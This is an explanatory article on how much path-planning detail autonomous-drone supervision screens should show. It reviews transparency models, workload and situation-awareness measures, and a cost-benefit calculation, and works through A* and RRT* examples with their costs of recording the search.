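# How much to show human supervisors about an autonomous vehicle's path planning

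## What supervisors of autonomous vehicles need to know, and how their understanding is measured

Delivery drones and other autonomous vehicles compute their own routes while a human supervisor watches. The supervisor may approve, reject or override what a vehicle does, but does not steer it continuously. Designers of the supervisor's screen have to decide how much to show about path planning, the computation that produces the route. If the screen shows only the planned path, the supervisor may not be able to tell a sensible detour from a mistake. Reasons, forecasts and rejected routes can help, but the supervisor has to read them, often within seconds and while watching other vehicles.

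Suppose a drone is carrying a parcel to a house two miles away. Halfway there, it turns east off its straight route and climbs from 200 feet to 350. The detour may be right, because a helicopter is coming in to land at a hospital ahead. Or the drone may be avoiding something that isn't there, on a longer route that its battery can barely cover. The supervisor, who has seven other drones to watch, has to decide whether to call it back, send it another way or let it continue.

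### The supervisor's job

At Flytrex, a delivery company in the Dallas area, one remote pilot watches up to 10 drones at a time, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review. The pilot follows deliveries from an operations centre and is trained to take over a drone if necessary. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind rose seconds after take-off, and the pilot brought the drone back.

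In 2022, each supervisor at Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, oversaw many flights across whole service areas, while the system planned its own routes, checked its own health and flagged problems (Wing, 2022). The Verge's *Alphabet’s Wing shows off drone deliveries from new command center* (2022) reported that supervisors had no joystick or live camera feed, and saw the drones only as dots on a map with figures such as speed and height. DroneDJ's *Wing offers a peek of its drone delivery remote command centers* (2022) described their work as watching the weather, the surrounding air traffic and the state of the system, answering alerts, and altering flights where necessary. Supervisors can intervene more in emergency searches. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) lists making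 a new plan, overriding a decision, revoking a permission and taking control temporarily.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects the pilot's role to keep shrinking. Its *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) would shift some responsibility for safety from humans to systems and from individuals to organisations, because many of the drones it covers don't need constant interaction with a pilot. Under the rule the FAA proposed in August 2025, a "flight coordinator" would oversee the aircraft and step in when safety required it. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* ("beyond visual line of sight") adds that a flight coordinator would not need a pilot certificate. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the final rule had been under government review since 10 July 2026 and that the FAA had until 7 December to issue it. If the final rule still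 doesn't require a certificate, designers can't assume that supervisors know what a pilot knows.

Zou and Borst, who study drone traffic at Delft University of Technology, argue that human supervision is needed because fully safe and reliable automation does not exist yet. The supervisor is there to step in when the planner is wrong. The job is hard to study because the best thing to do on most other flights is nothing, so a supervisor who accepts every plan will look competent nearly all the time.

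### What a path plan contains

A path plan is a series of points from the start to the goal, with an altitude and a time at each, from which the speeds follow. The planner has to respect constraints, limits that no acceptable path may break. Among the paths that respect them it looks for one with a low cost. For the parcel drone one could write:

minimise: *a* × length + *b* × energy + *c* × risk to people below

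subject to: altitude ≤ 400 feet; length ≤ what the battery allows; distance to other aircraft ≥ a safe minimum

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* express how much the operator cares about each item. The altitude limit comes from the FAA's proposal, which would also require drones to yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, note that length limits like this one are very common when a battery or an emergency restricts the time available.

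A supervisor needs to know whether a detour comes from a constraint or from a cost, and the two look the same on a map. If the drone turned east because the airspace over the hospital was closed, the straight route was forbidden, and the supervisor should check whether the closure is real. If it turned east because the planner gives heavy weight to risk to people below, the straight route was allowed but scored worse, and a supervisor might reasonably prefer it, for example when the drone is low on battery.

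### Four questions a display can answer

The simplest thing to show is what the vehicle will do. For the parcel drone, this is a line bending east, with the new altitude and the point where the drone rejoins its old route. The supervisor can see at once that 350 feet is still under the ceiling. To explain why the drone is changing course, the display must also show that a helicopter is approaching the hospital. The supervisor may also want to know the predicted outcome, perhaps a delivery one minute late, 30 per cent of the battery left on arrival, and half a mile between the drone and the helicopter at their closest, each with a margin of error. Finally, a display can show how the planner computed the route, including which alternatives it evaluated and how each scored.

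*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) introduced the influential SAT model, which distinguishes between a system's actions, its reasons and its projected outcomes. How the system searches for a path is a separate kind of information, because it concerns the planner more than the flight. Zou and Borst argue that the path is a direct result of the search, so a person who understands the search should also come to understand the path. That seems right for someone studying the algorithm, but it isn't enough for a supervisor. When a vehicle detours around a helicopter, the search runs the same way whether the helicopter is real or a sensor error. To find the error, the supervisor needs the reason for the detour and an independent way to check it, such as a camera picture or a traffic feed.

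### How feeling informed and deciding well come apart

A supervisor understands a planner when they can correctly say what it did and why, and can predict what it will do next. Situation awareness is about the present moment. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, following the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divide it into perceiving the environment, understanding why it is in its current state and projecting how it could develop. A supervisor can have one without the other. For example, someone who knows the planner thoroughly but was looking at another part of the map can miss that a drone turned ten seconds ago.

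Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Trust is a person's readiness to rely on the system. Chen and colleagues call trust that matches the system's reliability "calibrated trust", and they point out that a display showing that a planner is unreliable should make people trust the planner less. A rise in trust is therefore poor evidence that a display works.

Drone operators care most about task performance, which is the quality of the decisions. Chen and colleagues count a decision as successful when a person accepts a correct suggestion or overrides a wrong one with a correct adjustment. A decision fails when the person accepts a wrong suggestion, overrides a correct one, or replaces a wrong one with something equally wrong. A single percentage of correct decisions does not distinguish between these outcomes. If a planner is right on 95 flights out of 100, a supervisor who approves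 everything unread decides correctly 95 times but catches none of the five mistakes.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports despite available evidence against it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed seven people with drone experience, including pilots and developers, a recorded search in which a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. The drone's video was on the screen throughout, yet five of the seven accepted that a person was there. Of the online crowd workers who watched the same clip, 87.5 per cent understood what the drone was doing, so understanding the action did not protect people from believing a false reason for it. Misplaced trust may not explain all of this, because viewers may have been unable to make out the evidence in the video. The crowd workers complained about difficulty recognising objects twice as often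 for this clip as for the other four combined.

Supervisors can also feel informed when they are wrong. Confidence is calibrated when it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. In Zou and Borst's experiment, people who saw more of the planner's workings grew more confident in both their right and wrong answers, although they were still generally more confident in the right ones.

It is also common for supervisors not to need to know how the planner works. The Flytrex pilot who brought back a drone in rising wind needed to know about the wind and the drone, but not about how the software searches for routes. In the 2025 doctoral dissertation *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Zou concludes that showing the planner's workings can improve understanding, but that time pressure and workload may limit its use in operations, and that people may need less of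 it as they gain expertise or trust. Of these two reasons, only expertise is clearly good, since people can also stop looking because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### What the measures catch and miss

The most direct test of understanding is a quiz. Zou and Borst asked 40 university staff and students eight questions about a planner, such as whether it always finds the true shortest path, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Participants could also reply that they lacked the information to answer, which reduces guessing. The score measures what people learned about the algorithm, not whether they would have spotted a bad route. Because participants had up to an hour, it also can't show how much anyone would take in during a flight.

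Prediction tasks are closer to what supervisors do on the job. The researcher presents a new map or a new obstacle and asks where the vehicle will go. The choice of cases matters a lot, because anyone can predict that a drone will fly straight across an empty field. A person who has watched a hundred detours may also predict the next one out of habit, without being able to explain why the vehicle takes it.

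Many researchers measure situation awareness with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze a simulation partway through and ask the participant what was going on. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang adapted this to recorded missions of about 90 seconds, stopping the video after a drone had explained its behaviour and asking viewers to describe the situation in writing. The method measures what people have in memory at that moment, so a supervisor who can't recall a drone's altitude but knows where to find it in half a second will do badly on the test and perhaps quite well at work. Written descriptions are also incomplete, because people leave out things they noticed but thought unimportant.

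The usual measure of workload is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on people who work with groups of robots, notes that the questionnaire is not useful for tracking workload in real time. Designers also can't tell from a high score whether to add or remove detail. According to the survey, too much information can overwhelm people, but too little can also raise their workload, because they fill the gaps from other sources, including their own assumptions.

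The bigger weakness of workload questionnaires when comparing displays is that people rate the effort they made, and information they never noticed took no effort. In two of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's five clips, two drones reported events at the same time, with brief explanations in one clip and detailed explanations in the other. The crowd workers' median workload was 86.0 with the brief text and 84.5 with the detailed text, but 64 per cent of those who saw the brief version were aware of both events, against 48 per cent of those who saw the detailed one. The comparison is rough because the 78 participants were spread over five clips, which makes the groups small, and these two clips had the highest workload of the five, which may have left the score little room to rise. Even so, unchanged workload doesn't show that added detail was harmless unless someone also checked what people missed.

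Response time is hard to interpret, though it seems more objective, because a quick approval may come from good understanding or from not reading. Practice also affects it. People studying one of Zou and Borst's two algorithms answered questions faster as the display became more detailed. The added detail may have helped them learn faster, but they may also have sped up through repetition, because the levels of detail always came in the same order. Hussein and colleagues also list measures of intervention, such as the ratio of the time a person spends instructing a robot to the time it then works alone. A low ratio can mean that the planner is capable or that the supervisor is inattentive.

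Researchers use a secondary task to measure how much attention a person has to spare. The participant supervises the vehicles while doing something else, often listening for a rare tone among common ones. Hussein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did better at this listening task when the automation of their main task adapted to their mental state, which suggests that the adaptation left them more attention. However, the secondary task interferes with supervision, and some participants will neglect the vehicles to catch the tones.

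Eye tracking records where people look and for how long, and researchers also use pupil and blink measurements to estimate workload. It can show that a supervisor never looked at an explanation, which people may not report accurately. It can't show that someone who looked understood what they saw. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang did not report tracking anyone's eyes, but their participants' accounts show how large the gap between looking and understanding can be. Of the crowd workers who saw the drone follow a person who wasn't there, 81 per cent had checked its video or said that they wanted to. On average they answered 23 per cent of the questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for a clip in which the drone was right.

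## Theories of why more detail could help or harm

Researchers have theories about why extra detail helps a supervisor and about why it distracts, and the theories disagree about when each effect wins.

### The case for disclosure

Arguments for showing more usually start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues built on Endsley's account of situation awareness. The model sorts information about an agent, a robot or program that plans and acts for itself, into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty in the forecast.

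People who can't see a planner's reasons have to guess them, and they can't correct a mistake they don't know about. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that has allowed for three constraints, one of which doesn't matter. The human may know this from a report that the planner never received, but will only spot the problem if the display lists the constraints. For example, a parcel drone might go round a school because its planner gives weight to the children in the playground. A supervisor who knows that the school is closed for the holidays can send the drone straight over if the screen shows that the school is the reason for the detour.

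The 2018 paper also revised the model so that information flows both ways, with the agent learning the human's goals and reasoning too. The levels now affect one another as well. A change of plan alters which constraints matter and what outcome to expect, and a failed forecast prompts a new plan. An explanation on a display can therefore be out of date seconds after the supervisor starts reading it.

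Even the SAT model doesn't recommend showing everything all the time. In Endsley's account, understanding builds on perception, and projection builds on understanding, but Chen and colleagues describe their levels as "simply different aspects" of transparency. They suggest that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short. They expected workload to rise with the amount of information, though less so if the software does some of the calculations for the supervisor, such as estimating the chance of success.

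### Kinds of information and amounts of it

Experimenters have treated the numbered levels as a scale. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), eight of them based on the SAT model, and found that all 17 added information cumulatively. But a forecast is a different kind of information from a reason, and someone at level 3 has both the forecast and more to read. If they decide better than someone at level 2, the forecast may have helped, and might have helped even more without the reasons. If they decide worse, the forecast may be confusing, or the whole screen may take too long to read.

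The levels of transparency also differ between experiments. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, compared five early studies and found that the first level usually showed only the plan and the second added the agent's reasoning. The third level was a predicted outcome in some studies, a statement of uncertainty in another, and the time the agent had received its information in another.

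The amount of detail alone is a poor guide to whether it will help. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an experiment in which a planning agent called RoboLeader advised people to reroute a convoy. When the message gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people were less likely to accept the advice uncritically and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the fog report, for example one hour, the results were about as poor as with no reason. One extra number adds very little reading, so it's more likely that people didn't know what to make of an hour-old report of fog, which is roughly how the researchers explain it too.

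An experimenter could separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of its amount by showing the forecast without the reasons, or by giving the same reasons in 10 words and in 50. A result from a cumulative design, in which each display adds to the previous one, can still help someone choose between those exact displays, but it doesn't establish which part of the display caused the result.

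### Limited working memory and narrowed attention

Cognitive load theory comes from research on teaching. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) starts from the fact that new information has to pass through working memory, which can hold only a few items for a short time. These limits effectively disappear for things a person has already learned and stored in long-term memory. In the paper's example, a fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one item, while a beginner has to assemble it from a row of squiggles.

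Cognitive load theory distinguishes between the load from a task and the load from its presentation. To judge the drone's detour, a supervisor has to relate the helicopter's track, the drone's track, the remaining battery and the time. This is intrinsic load, and only a simpler task or a more expert supervisor can reduce it. If the battery level is in one panel, the helicopter in another and the reason in a paragraph under the map, the supervisor has to remember each item while looking for the next. This is extraneous load, which a better layout can reduce. Both use the same working memory, so effort spent searching the screen isn't available for judging the plan.

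Sweller and his co-authors write about learning, whereas a supervisor mostly makes decisions, but the limits on memory apply to both. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013, first published in 1995), Horvitz and Barry cite a classic finding that people can consider only five to nine items at once, and another that the number falls to two in surroundings full of distractions. They conclude that even information that takes no computing resources to display can cause harmful delays and errors in an emergency.

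Differences in expertise make it harder for designers to decide how much detail to show. An experienced drone pilot may see a low battery and a headwind as one familiar situation, while a newcomer has to work out how they combine. The newcomer therefore needs an explanation more but has less capacity to read it. Flight coordinators without a pilot certificate may often be in this position.

Endsley describes two further ways to lose track of a situation. In data overload, information changes faster than a person can take it in, leaving gaps in their picture of events. In attentional tunnelling, the person fixes on one display or problem and stops scanning the rest. A single absorbing explanation can cause tunnelling even on an uncrowded screen. A supervisor who spends half a minute working out why one drone turned east may not notice that another has stopped climbing.

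More detail about what automation is doing could harm supervision by distracting people from the system it controls. Van de Merwe and colleagues review three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. In the first two, displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing, with some of this information right beside the components, and operators reported less workload and responded faster. In the third, an agent ran much of the plant and separate screens showed its activities. Operators with those screens detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks, but reported no change in workload. The reviewers suggest that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant and that operators struggled to watch both. The automation also differed between the experiments, so the position of the information may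 not fully explain the results.

### Constraints that people can see

In ecological interface design, an approach that Vicente and Rasmussen set out in 1992, designers draw the limits of a task so that people can see what is possible instead of calculating it. On this view, adding a fact to a display does not always mean it takes more effort to use, so designers need not ration facts.

Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, compare two ways to show how far a drone can fly. One is a battery gauge. The other is an outline on the map around every place the drone could visit and still reach its destination. The geometry is simple if one ignores wind. Let *R* be the distance the drone can still fly. It can pass through a point *P* only if

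distance from drone to *P* + distance from *P* to destination ≤ *R*

The points that satisfy this form an ellipse with the drone and the destination at its foci. If the drone has range *R* and the destination is a distance *d* away, the ellipse extends ½√(*R*² − *d*²) to either side at its widest. With one mile to go and enough charge for 1.5 miles, that is 0.56 miles. If the range drops to 1.2 miles, this half-width shrinks to 0.33 miles, and a detour that swings half a mile to the east now extends outside the outline. A supervisor with only the gauge would have to convert a percentage into miles and compare the result with the length of the route.

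Although the outline adds a shape to the screen, it can reduce the supervisor's total effort by sparing them a calculation. The drone can't complete a route that leaves the ellipse, but a winding route inside it can also be too long, so the outline is only a partial check.

Constraints that aren't about space are harder to draw. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell for choosing between several vehicles. Larger icons mark the vehicles that would arrive sooner, and opacity shows how well each vehicle suits the task. A supervisor can then quickly see why the planner passed over the nearest vehicle. Chen and colleagues also report that studies consistently found that ecological displays helped people understand agents and predict their behaviour. But they warn about another design, which combines five kinds of evidence about risk in a single icon. It has too many combinations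 to remember, and two icons that look nearly the same can mean different things.

Drawn constraints can also mislead supervisors when the data behind them is wrong, because a closed area drawn around a sensor error looks as convincing as a real one.

The workload results are compatible with the ecological view. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, only two of the experiments that measured workload found an increase with more transparency, and the rest found no change or a reduction. They suggest that putting information on the screen can leave people with less to hold in working memory. However, most of these measures were questionnaires, and some people may have skipped the added detail, so the results support the ecological view less strongly than they appear to.

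### Operational, domain and engineering transparency

The SAT model covers little of how a planner searches, and ecological design concerns the world in which the planner works. Zou and Borst combine the two in a scheme for path planning. Operational transparency covers what the system is doing and what will result, engineering transparency covers its inner workings, and domain transparency covers the limits that apply to both humans and machines. They divide these into seven categories, shown here with examples for the parcel drone.

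| Type | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Solution | The route bending east, with the climb to 350 feet |
| Operational | Purpose or intent | Arrive as soon as possible without coming too close to other aircraft |
| Operational | Expected outcomes | Half a mile from the helicopter at the closest point, one minute late |
| Domain | Domain constraints | The area the battery allows, closed airspace, the required separation |
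| Engineering | Explored solutions | The other routes the planner tried, including one to the west |
| Engineering | Cost function and values | The score of each of those routes |
| Engineering | Computational process | The order in which the planner tried them |

Domain constraints count as both operational and engineering information, because they explain why the chosen route is acceptable and why the planner never searched beyond a certain area. Zou and Borst expect supervisors with enough operational information to need little engineering information until something goes wrong. If a drone fails to find a route, the supervisor could first check what would happen on the old one, then check limits such as the battery and the wind. They would need to examine the search itself only after that, and might find that its grid was too coarse to contain a usable path. This order suits progressive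 disclosure, in which the screen gives a brief account first and more on request.

The scheme avoids the main fault of numbered levels because its categories are explicitly kinds of information. Its boundary between operational and engineering information is less convincing for planners that balance several aims. Such a planner's scores would show at once whether the straight route was forbidden or merely scored worse, but the scheme classes them as engineering information. Zou and Borst's own planner searches for the fastest conflict-free route, so there are fewer such trade-offs to explain.

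### What nine seconds of reading are worth

Designers can't tell from any of these theories whether a particular explanation is worth including, but a rough calculation can help. Suppose, using invented figures, that some extra detail takes 9 seconds to read and gives the supervisor, for each plan, a 0.02 chance of catching a bad plan they would otherwise have approved. If a missed bad plan does 1,000 units of harm, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units per plan.

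Suppose an explanation of the vehicle's plan takes 9 seconds to read and its benefit is worth 20 units. If a second of the supervisor's attention is worth 1 unit, reading uses 9 units and the explanation is worth showing. If the supervisor is watching several drones and a second is worth 3 units, reading uses 27 units and the explanation does more harm than good. The break-even point is 20 ÷ 9, or about 2.2 units per second. The designer could keep the explanation on the busy shift by cutting it to 6 seconds, which would use 18 units, if supervisors still caught as many bad plans with the shorter version.

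The figure of 0.02 combines how often plans are bad with how much the detail helps when they are. For example, one plan in 20 might be bad, and the detail might raise the chance of spotting it from 30 to 70 per cent, which gives 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. In general, the detail pays if

*p* × *g* × *L* > *t* × *v*

Here *p* is the share of plans that are bad, *g* is the increase in the chance of catching a bad plan, *L* is the loss from missing one, *t* is the reading time in seconds and *v* is the value of a second of the supervisor's time. That value depends on what else the supervisor could be preventing, so it is close to zero with one drone in calm weather and much higher with ten drones in a rising wind.

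Detail therefore loses value as planners improve. If only one plan in 100 is bad, the benefit falls to 4 units, which does not justify nine seconds even if each second is valued at the lower rate. Yet people also become less likely to notice problems as automation becomes more reliable, so they are more likely to miss the rare bad plan. Operators can partly address this problem by showing detail only for unusual plans, if bad plans are more common among them.

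Horvitz and Barry worked out a fuller version of this calculation for engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters from NASA's Mission Control. They define the net value of revealing information as

expected value of the best action with it, after the time to read it − expected value of the best action without it, taken sooner

Information that doesn't change the action has no value, even before counting the delay. By this measure, an explanation that reassures supervisors about plans they would have approved anyway has no value, even if they like it. A second version of the formula replaces the ideal decision maker with a model of how real operators, including novices, would respond to a given display.

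The method relies on software that can already work out the best action from all the data. A path planner would replace any plan it could identify as bad, so the supervisor is there to catch the bad plans it can't identify. Drone operators would therefore have to estimate *p* and *g* from experiments and past flights.

The simple inequality also leaves out good plans that the detail leads people to reject. Suppose it causes one extra wrong rejection in every 50 good plans, with a loss of 300 units each time. If 95 per cent of plans are good, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × 300 = 5.7 units per plan, about half of the 11-unit surplus on the quiet shift. Delay matters too, because a drone flying at 30 miles an hour covers about 400 feet in nine seconds and may pass the place where it should have turned. The inequality also omits a possible benefit, which is that a new supervisor who reads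 20 explanations may judge the next hundred plans better even without them. Finally, the result depends on people reading what is on the screen. If they ignore the text, they save the nine seconds, but the text can still clutter the map.

### Predictions that experiments can test

The SAT model suggests that supervisors will make better decisions when they see reasons and forecasts along with the path. According to cognitive load theory, this benefit should shrink, and eventually become a harm, as supervisors oversee more vehicles or have less time for each plan. An experiment with one vehicle and no time limit can't distinguish between the two predictions. A better test would use the same displays with one, four and ten vehicles.

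Ecological design predicts that supervisors will do better when a battery limit appears as an outline on the map than as a sentence, probably with the largest advantage when they are in a hurry. Cognitive load theory also predicts an advantage for the outline, provided that it saves the supervisor from combining several items in memory. If only the amount of information mattered, the two formats should work equally well.

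Zou and Borst's scheme implies that showing the search will add little on normal flights and more when the planner fails. But their 2025 paper argues that people who understand the search should come to understand the path, which would imply a benefit on normal flights too. Both can be true if supervisors do gain this understanding but it rarely changes what they do.

Attentional tunnelling should harm the supervisor's performance on tasks other than judging the plan that the display explains. The supervisor may judge that plan better than before but respond late to a different drone. Researchers who score only decisions about the explained plan would record an improvement and miss the late response.

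## What can be extracted from a path planner, and at what computing cost

A display can only show extra detail that software can produce in time, and how hard this is depends on the planner. Some planners build a record of the routes they try, so a designer only has to save it. Planners that learn by trial and error usually keep no such record, so other software has to work out an explanation afterwards.

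### How A* finds a path

Many planners divide the map into cells and search them with A* ("A star"), an algorithm that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). For each cell *n* that it reaches, A* calculates

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g* is the lowest cost found so far for a route from the start to the cell, and *h* is the estimated cost from the cell to the goal.

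Suppose the parcel drone must get from B1 to B4 on the map below. It can move up, down, left or right, and a helicopter blocks B3. Entering a cell adds 1 to the running total *g*, or 2 in row C, where there are houses below. The estimate *h* is the number of moves that would remain if nothing were in the way. Each entry shows *g* + *h* = *f* at the end of the search.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
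| A | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| B | 0 + 3 = 3 (start) | 1 + 2 = 3 | blocked | 5 + 0 = 5 (goal) |
| C | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | not reached | not reached |

The planner starts at B1 and scores its neighbours: 3 for B2, 5 for A1 and 6 for C1. These cells are now "open", meaning the planner has reached them but hasn't yet scored their neighbours. It then expands the open cell with the lowest score, B2, by marking it "closed" and scoring its neighbours. A2 gets 5 and C2 gets 6. A1 and A2 are now tied at 5. The algorithm can break ties arbitrarily, and here it takes the cell nearer the goal, so it expands A2, then A3, then A4. It stops when it selects the goal, B4. The planner has stored a link from each cell to the one before it, and following these links back from B4 gives the route B1, B2, A2, A3, A4, B4, with a total score of 5.

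Hart and colleagues proved that A* finds the lowest-cost route as long as *h* is never higher than the true remaining cost. In the example, the cells still open at the end have scores of 5 or 6. A route through one of these cells can't cost less than the cell's score, so no unfinished route can cost less than 5.

The search leaves behind the scores, the links and the lists of open and closed cells, all of which a screen could show. But the scores are easy to misread. C2 has a score of 6, while the full route south through C2, C3 and C4 would total 8. The planner stopped before it had to calculate that total. A display that labelled the southern route "6" would make the rejected option look better than it is.

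The same problem can arise in the web-based visualiser that Zou and Borst built. A user can click on any explored cell to see a route through it and how much longer that route is. Instead of running a new search, the software joins the explored part of the route to an expected part that points towards the target, so the extra distance shown may be too low if there are obstacles between the cell and the target. Running a new search through the clicked cell would fix this, but the user would have to wait for it.

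### How RRT* grows a tree

On an ordinary grid, A* can only turn in steps of 45 degrees, even with diagonal moves. Sampling planners avoid this by choosing points at random instead of using a fixed grid. The basic version, the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), picks a random point on the map, finds the nearest point already in its tree, and grows a branch from there towards the new point, up to a maximum length. It discards any branch that hits an obstacle and repeats the process until a branch reaches the goal.

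RRT finds a route but usually not the best one. In *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, Karaman and Frazzoli (2011) proved that the cost of its solution almost surely settles above the optimum, however many points it samples. Their improved version, RRT*, also reconnects existing points when a new point gives them a lower-cost route. Suppose a new point has a cost of 6, and the step from it to a neighbour adds 2. If the neighbour's current cost is 9, going through the new point would reduce it to 8, so RRT* reconnects the neighbour through that point. As RRT* takes more samples, the cost of its route almost surely approaches the optimum.

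A real planner has to stop after a limited number of samples, so its route may be longer than necessary, and a second run may give a different one. A supervisor could see a drone's route change even though nothing in the airspace has changed. Routes through narrow gaps are also hard to find, because few random points fall inside the gaps. In tests by Zou and Borst, RRT took 18 days, including the time to extract its trees, to solve 1,200 problems on a game map with very narrow passages. A sampling planner that finds no route may have missed one that exists, and a picture of the sampled points could help an engineer see where.

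### Six levels of detail

A* and RRT* both build a search tree, the branching set of partial routes from the start, although they look very different. Zou and Borst used this shared structure to define six transparency levels that work for either kind of planner. Each level includes everything from the levels before it.

| Level | What it adds | With A* | With RRT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Final path | The chosen route | The chosen route |
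| 1 | Search space | The area that limits such as the battery allow | The same area |
| 2 | Graph | The grid of cells | The random points |
| 3 | Explored nodes | The open and closed cells | The points in the tree |
| 4 | Search tree | The links between cells | The branches between points |
| 5 | Search process | An animation of cells being added | An animation of branches growing and reconnecting |

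Information on alternatives becomes more useful at the higher levels. At Level 3, a user can click on a place to compare costs, and at Level 4 they can pick a different route from the tree for the vehicle to follow. Level 5 adds a slider for moving forwards or backwards through the search.

Zou and Borst's Level 3 shows a set of places the planner searched, whereas Level 3 in the SAT model is a forecast. They left out the flight's purpose and expected outcomes because their planners only search for short paths and aren't designed for a particular operation. Even at Level 5, the most detailed level shown to the 40 people in their experiment, a supervisor wouldn't learn whether a parcel will be late.

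### What it costs to save the search

To save memory, planners usually keep only the latest version of the search tree. Software that shows the whole process has to store more. It can either store the complete tree after every step or record only the new branches and rebuild the trees later. In the small A* example, the tree has 3 links after the first expansion, then 5, 6, 7 and 8. Storing every tree takes 29 links in total, compared with 8 when only the new branches are recorded. The difference grows quickly in a long search.

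Zou and Borst measured the difference on about 230,000 problems from four sets of maps: two from computer games, one of city streets and one with random obstacles. The table shows the average extra time as a multiple of the original planning time, so 1 means the extra work took as long as the planning.

| Maps | A*: extract every tree during the search | A*: record new branches only | A*: build every tree from the record | RRT*: extract every tree during the search | RRT*: record new branches only |
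|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dragon Age: Origins* | 69.0 | 0.20 | 30.3 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| *Baldur's Gate II* | 15.1 | 0.17 | 6.6 | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| City streets | 24.0 | 0.25 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.011 |
| Random obstacles | 52.3 | 0.18 | 21.5 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

At the *Dragon Age* ratios, a plan that takes A* 10 milliseconds would need another 690 milliseconds if the software extracted every tree while planning. Recording the branches would add only 2 milliseconds. Building all the trees from that record would take about 300 milliseconds, but the software can do this after the drone has its route, and only if someone asks to see the search. Building just the final tree, which is enough for Level 4, takes far less computation.

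Zou and Borst say in their discussion that recording slows planning by less than 20 per cent. This is just about right overall, since the plain average of the four A* figures is 19.96 per cent. But the figure for city streets, which is probably more relevant to a delivery company, is 24.8 per cent.

The ratios for RRT* are low because it spends a lot of time on each branch, so the same amount of extraction is a smaller share of the total. They don't mean that its search would appear on the screen sooner. The researchers also stopped the sampling planners as soon as they found a route, before improving it. The tests used flat maps and ran in JavaScript on a laptop, so the absolute times would differ on a drone's own computer or in three dimensions. The advantage of recording first and extracting later should carry over, because it comes from not copying the same branches repeatedly.

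### Why this path and not that one

A supervisor who expected a particular route may not want to look through a whole tree. They want a contrastive explanation of why the planner chose its path over the one they expected. Suppose the planner picks the path with the lowest score, and it gives path A a score of 12 and path B, which the supervisor expected, a score of 15. B's score includes a penalty of 5 for risk to people below. Without the penalty, B would score 10, so the planner would choose B if the penalty were below 2. A supervisor who knows that the street under path B is closed to the public can then question the penalty without knowing anything about the algorithm.

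On a real map this is harder, because a change that makes B better than A may make some third path the best. Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (2021), look for the smallest set of map changes that would make the user's path the best one. Their faster method first finds changes that make B better than A, then runs the planner on the changed map. If the planner returns another path, C, the method looks for changes that make B better than both A and C, and repeats this process until B is the best path.

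The method was tested on a map of a campus in Barcelona, where each metre of a robot's path counted as 1 unit on easy ground and 8 on stairs and near obstacles. On a laptop, the method took 0.4 to 1.6 seconds to answer each of ten questions. Solving the whole problem in one go took 62 to 84 seconds. A general search method was slightly quicker on the two simplest questions but did not finish the three hardest within an hour.

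The answers can be unwieldy. One required changes to 37 patches of ground, and there were 22 sets of changes of that size. The software could show any of them, so the reason a user sees is partly arbitrary. This matters less for someone designing a game map, who can edit the terrain. A supervisor can't remove a staircase, so a method limited to changing things that might be wrong or out of date, such as an airspace closure or a risk penalty, would probably be more useful.

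*Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation* describes Vos and Lutz's (2026) entry to a 2025 competition on explaining wheelchair routes in Amsterdam. Their software might tell a user that their suggested route would have been best if one of its roads were not a cycle path. It also adds competing routes one at a time. On the final test problems it took 9.0 seconds on average, against 118.8 for the next-fastest entry, but it came fourth for the quality of its solutions. Nine seconds is acceptable before take-off, but too long when a drone is heading for a helicopter and the supervisor still has to read the explanation. Vos and Lutz expect much longer times when the user's route is far worse than the best one.

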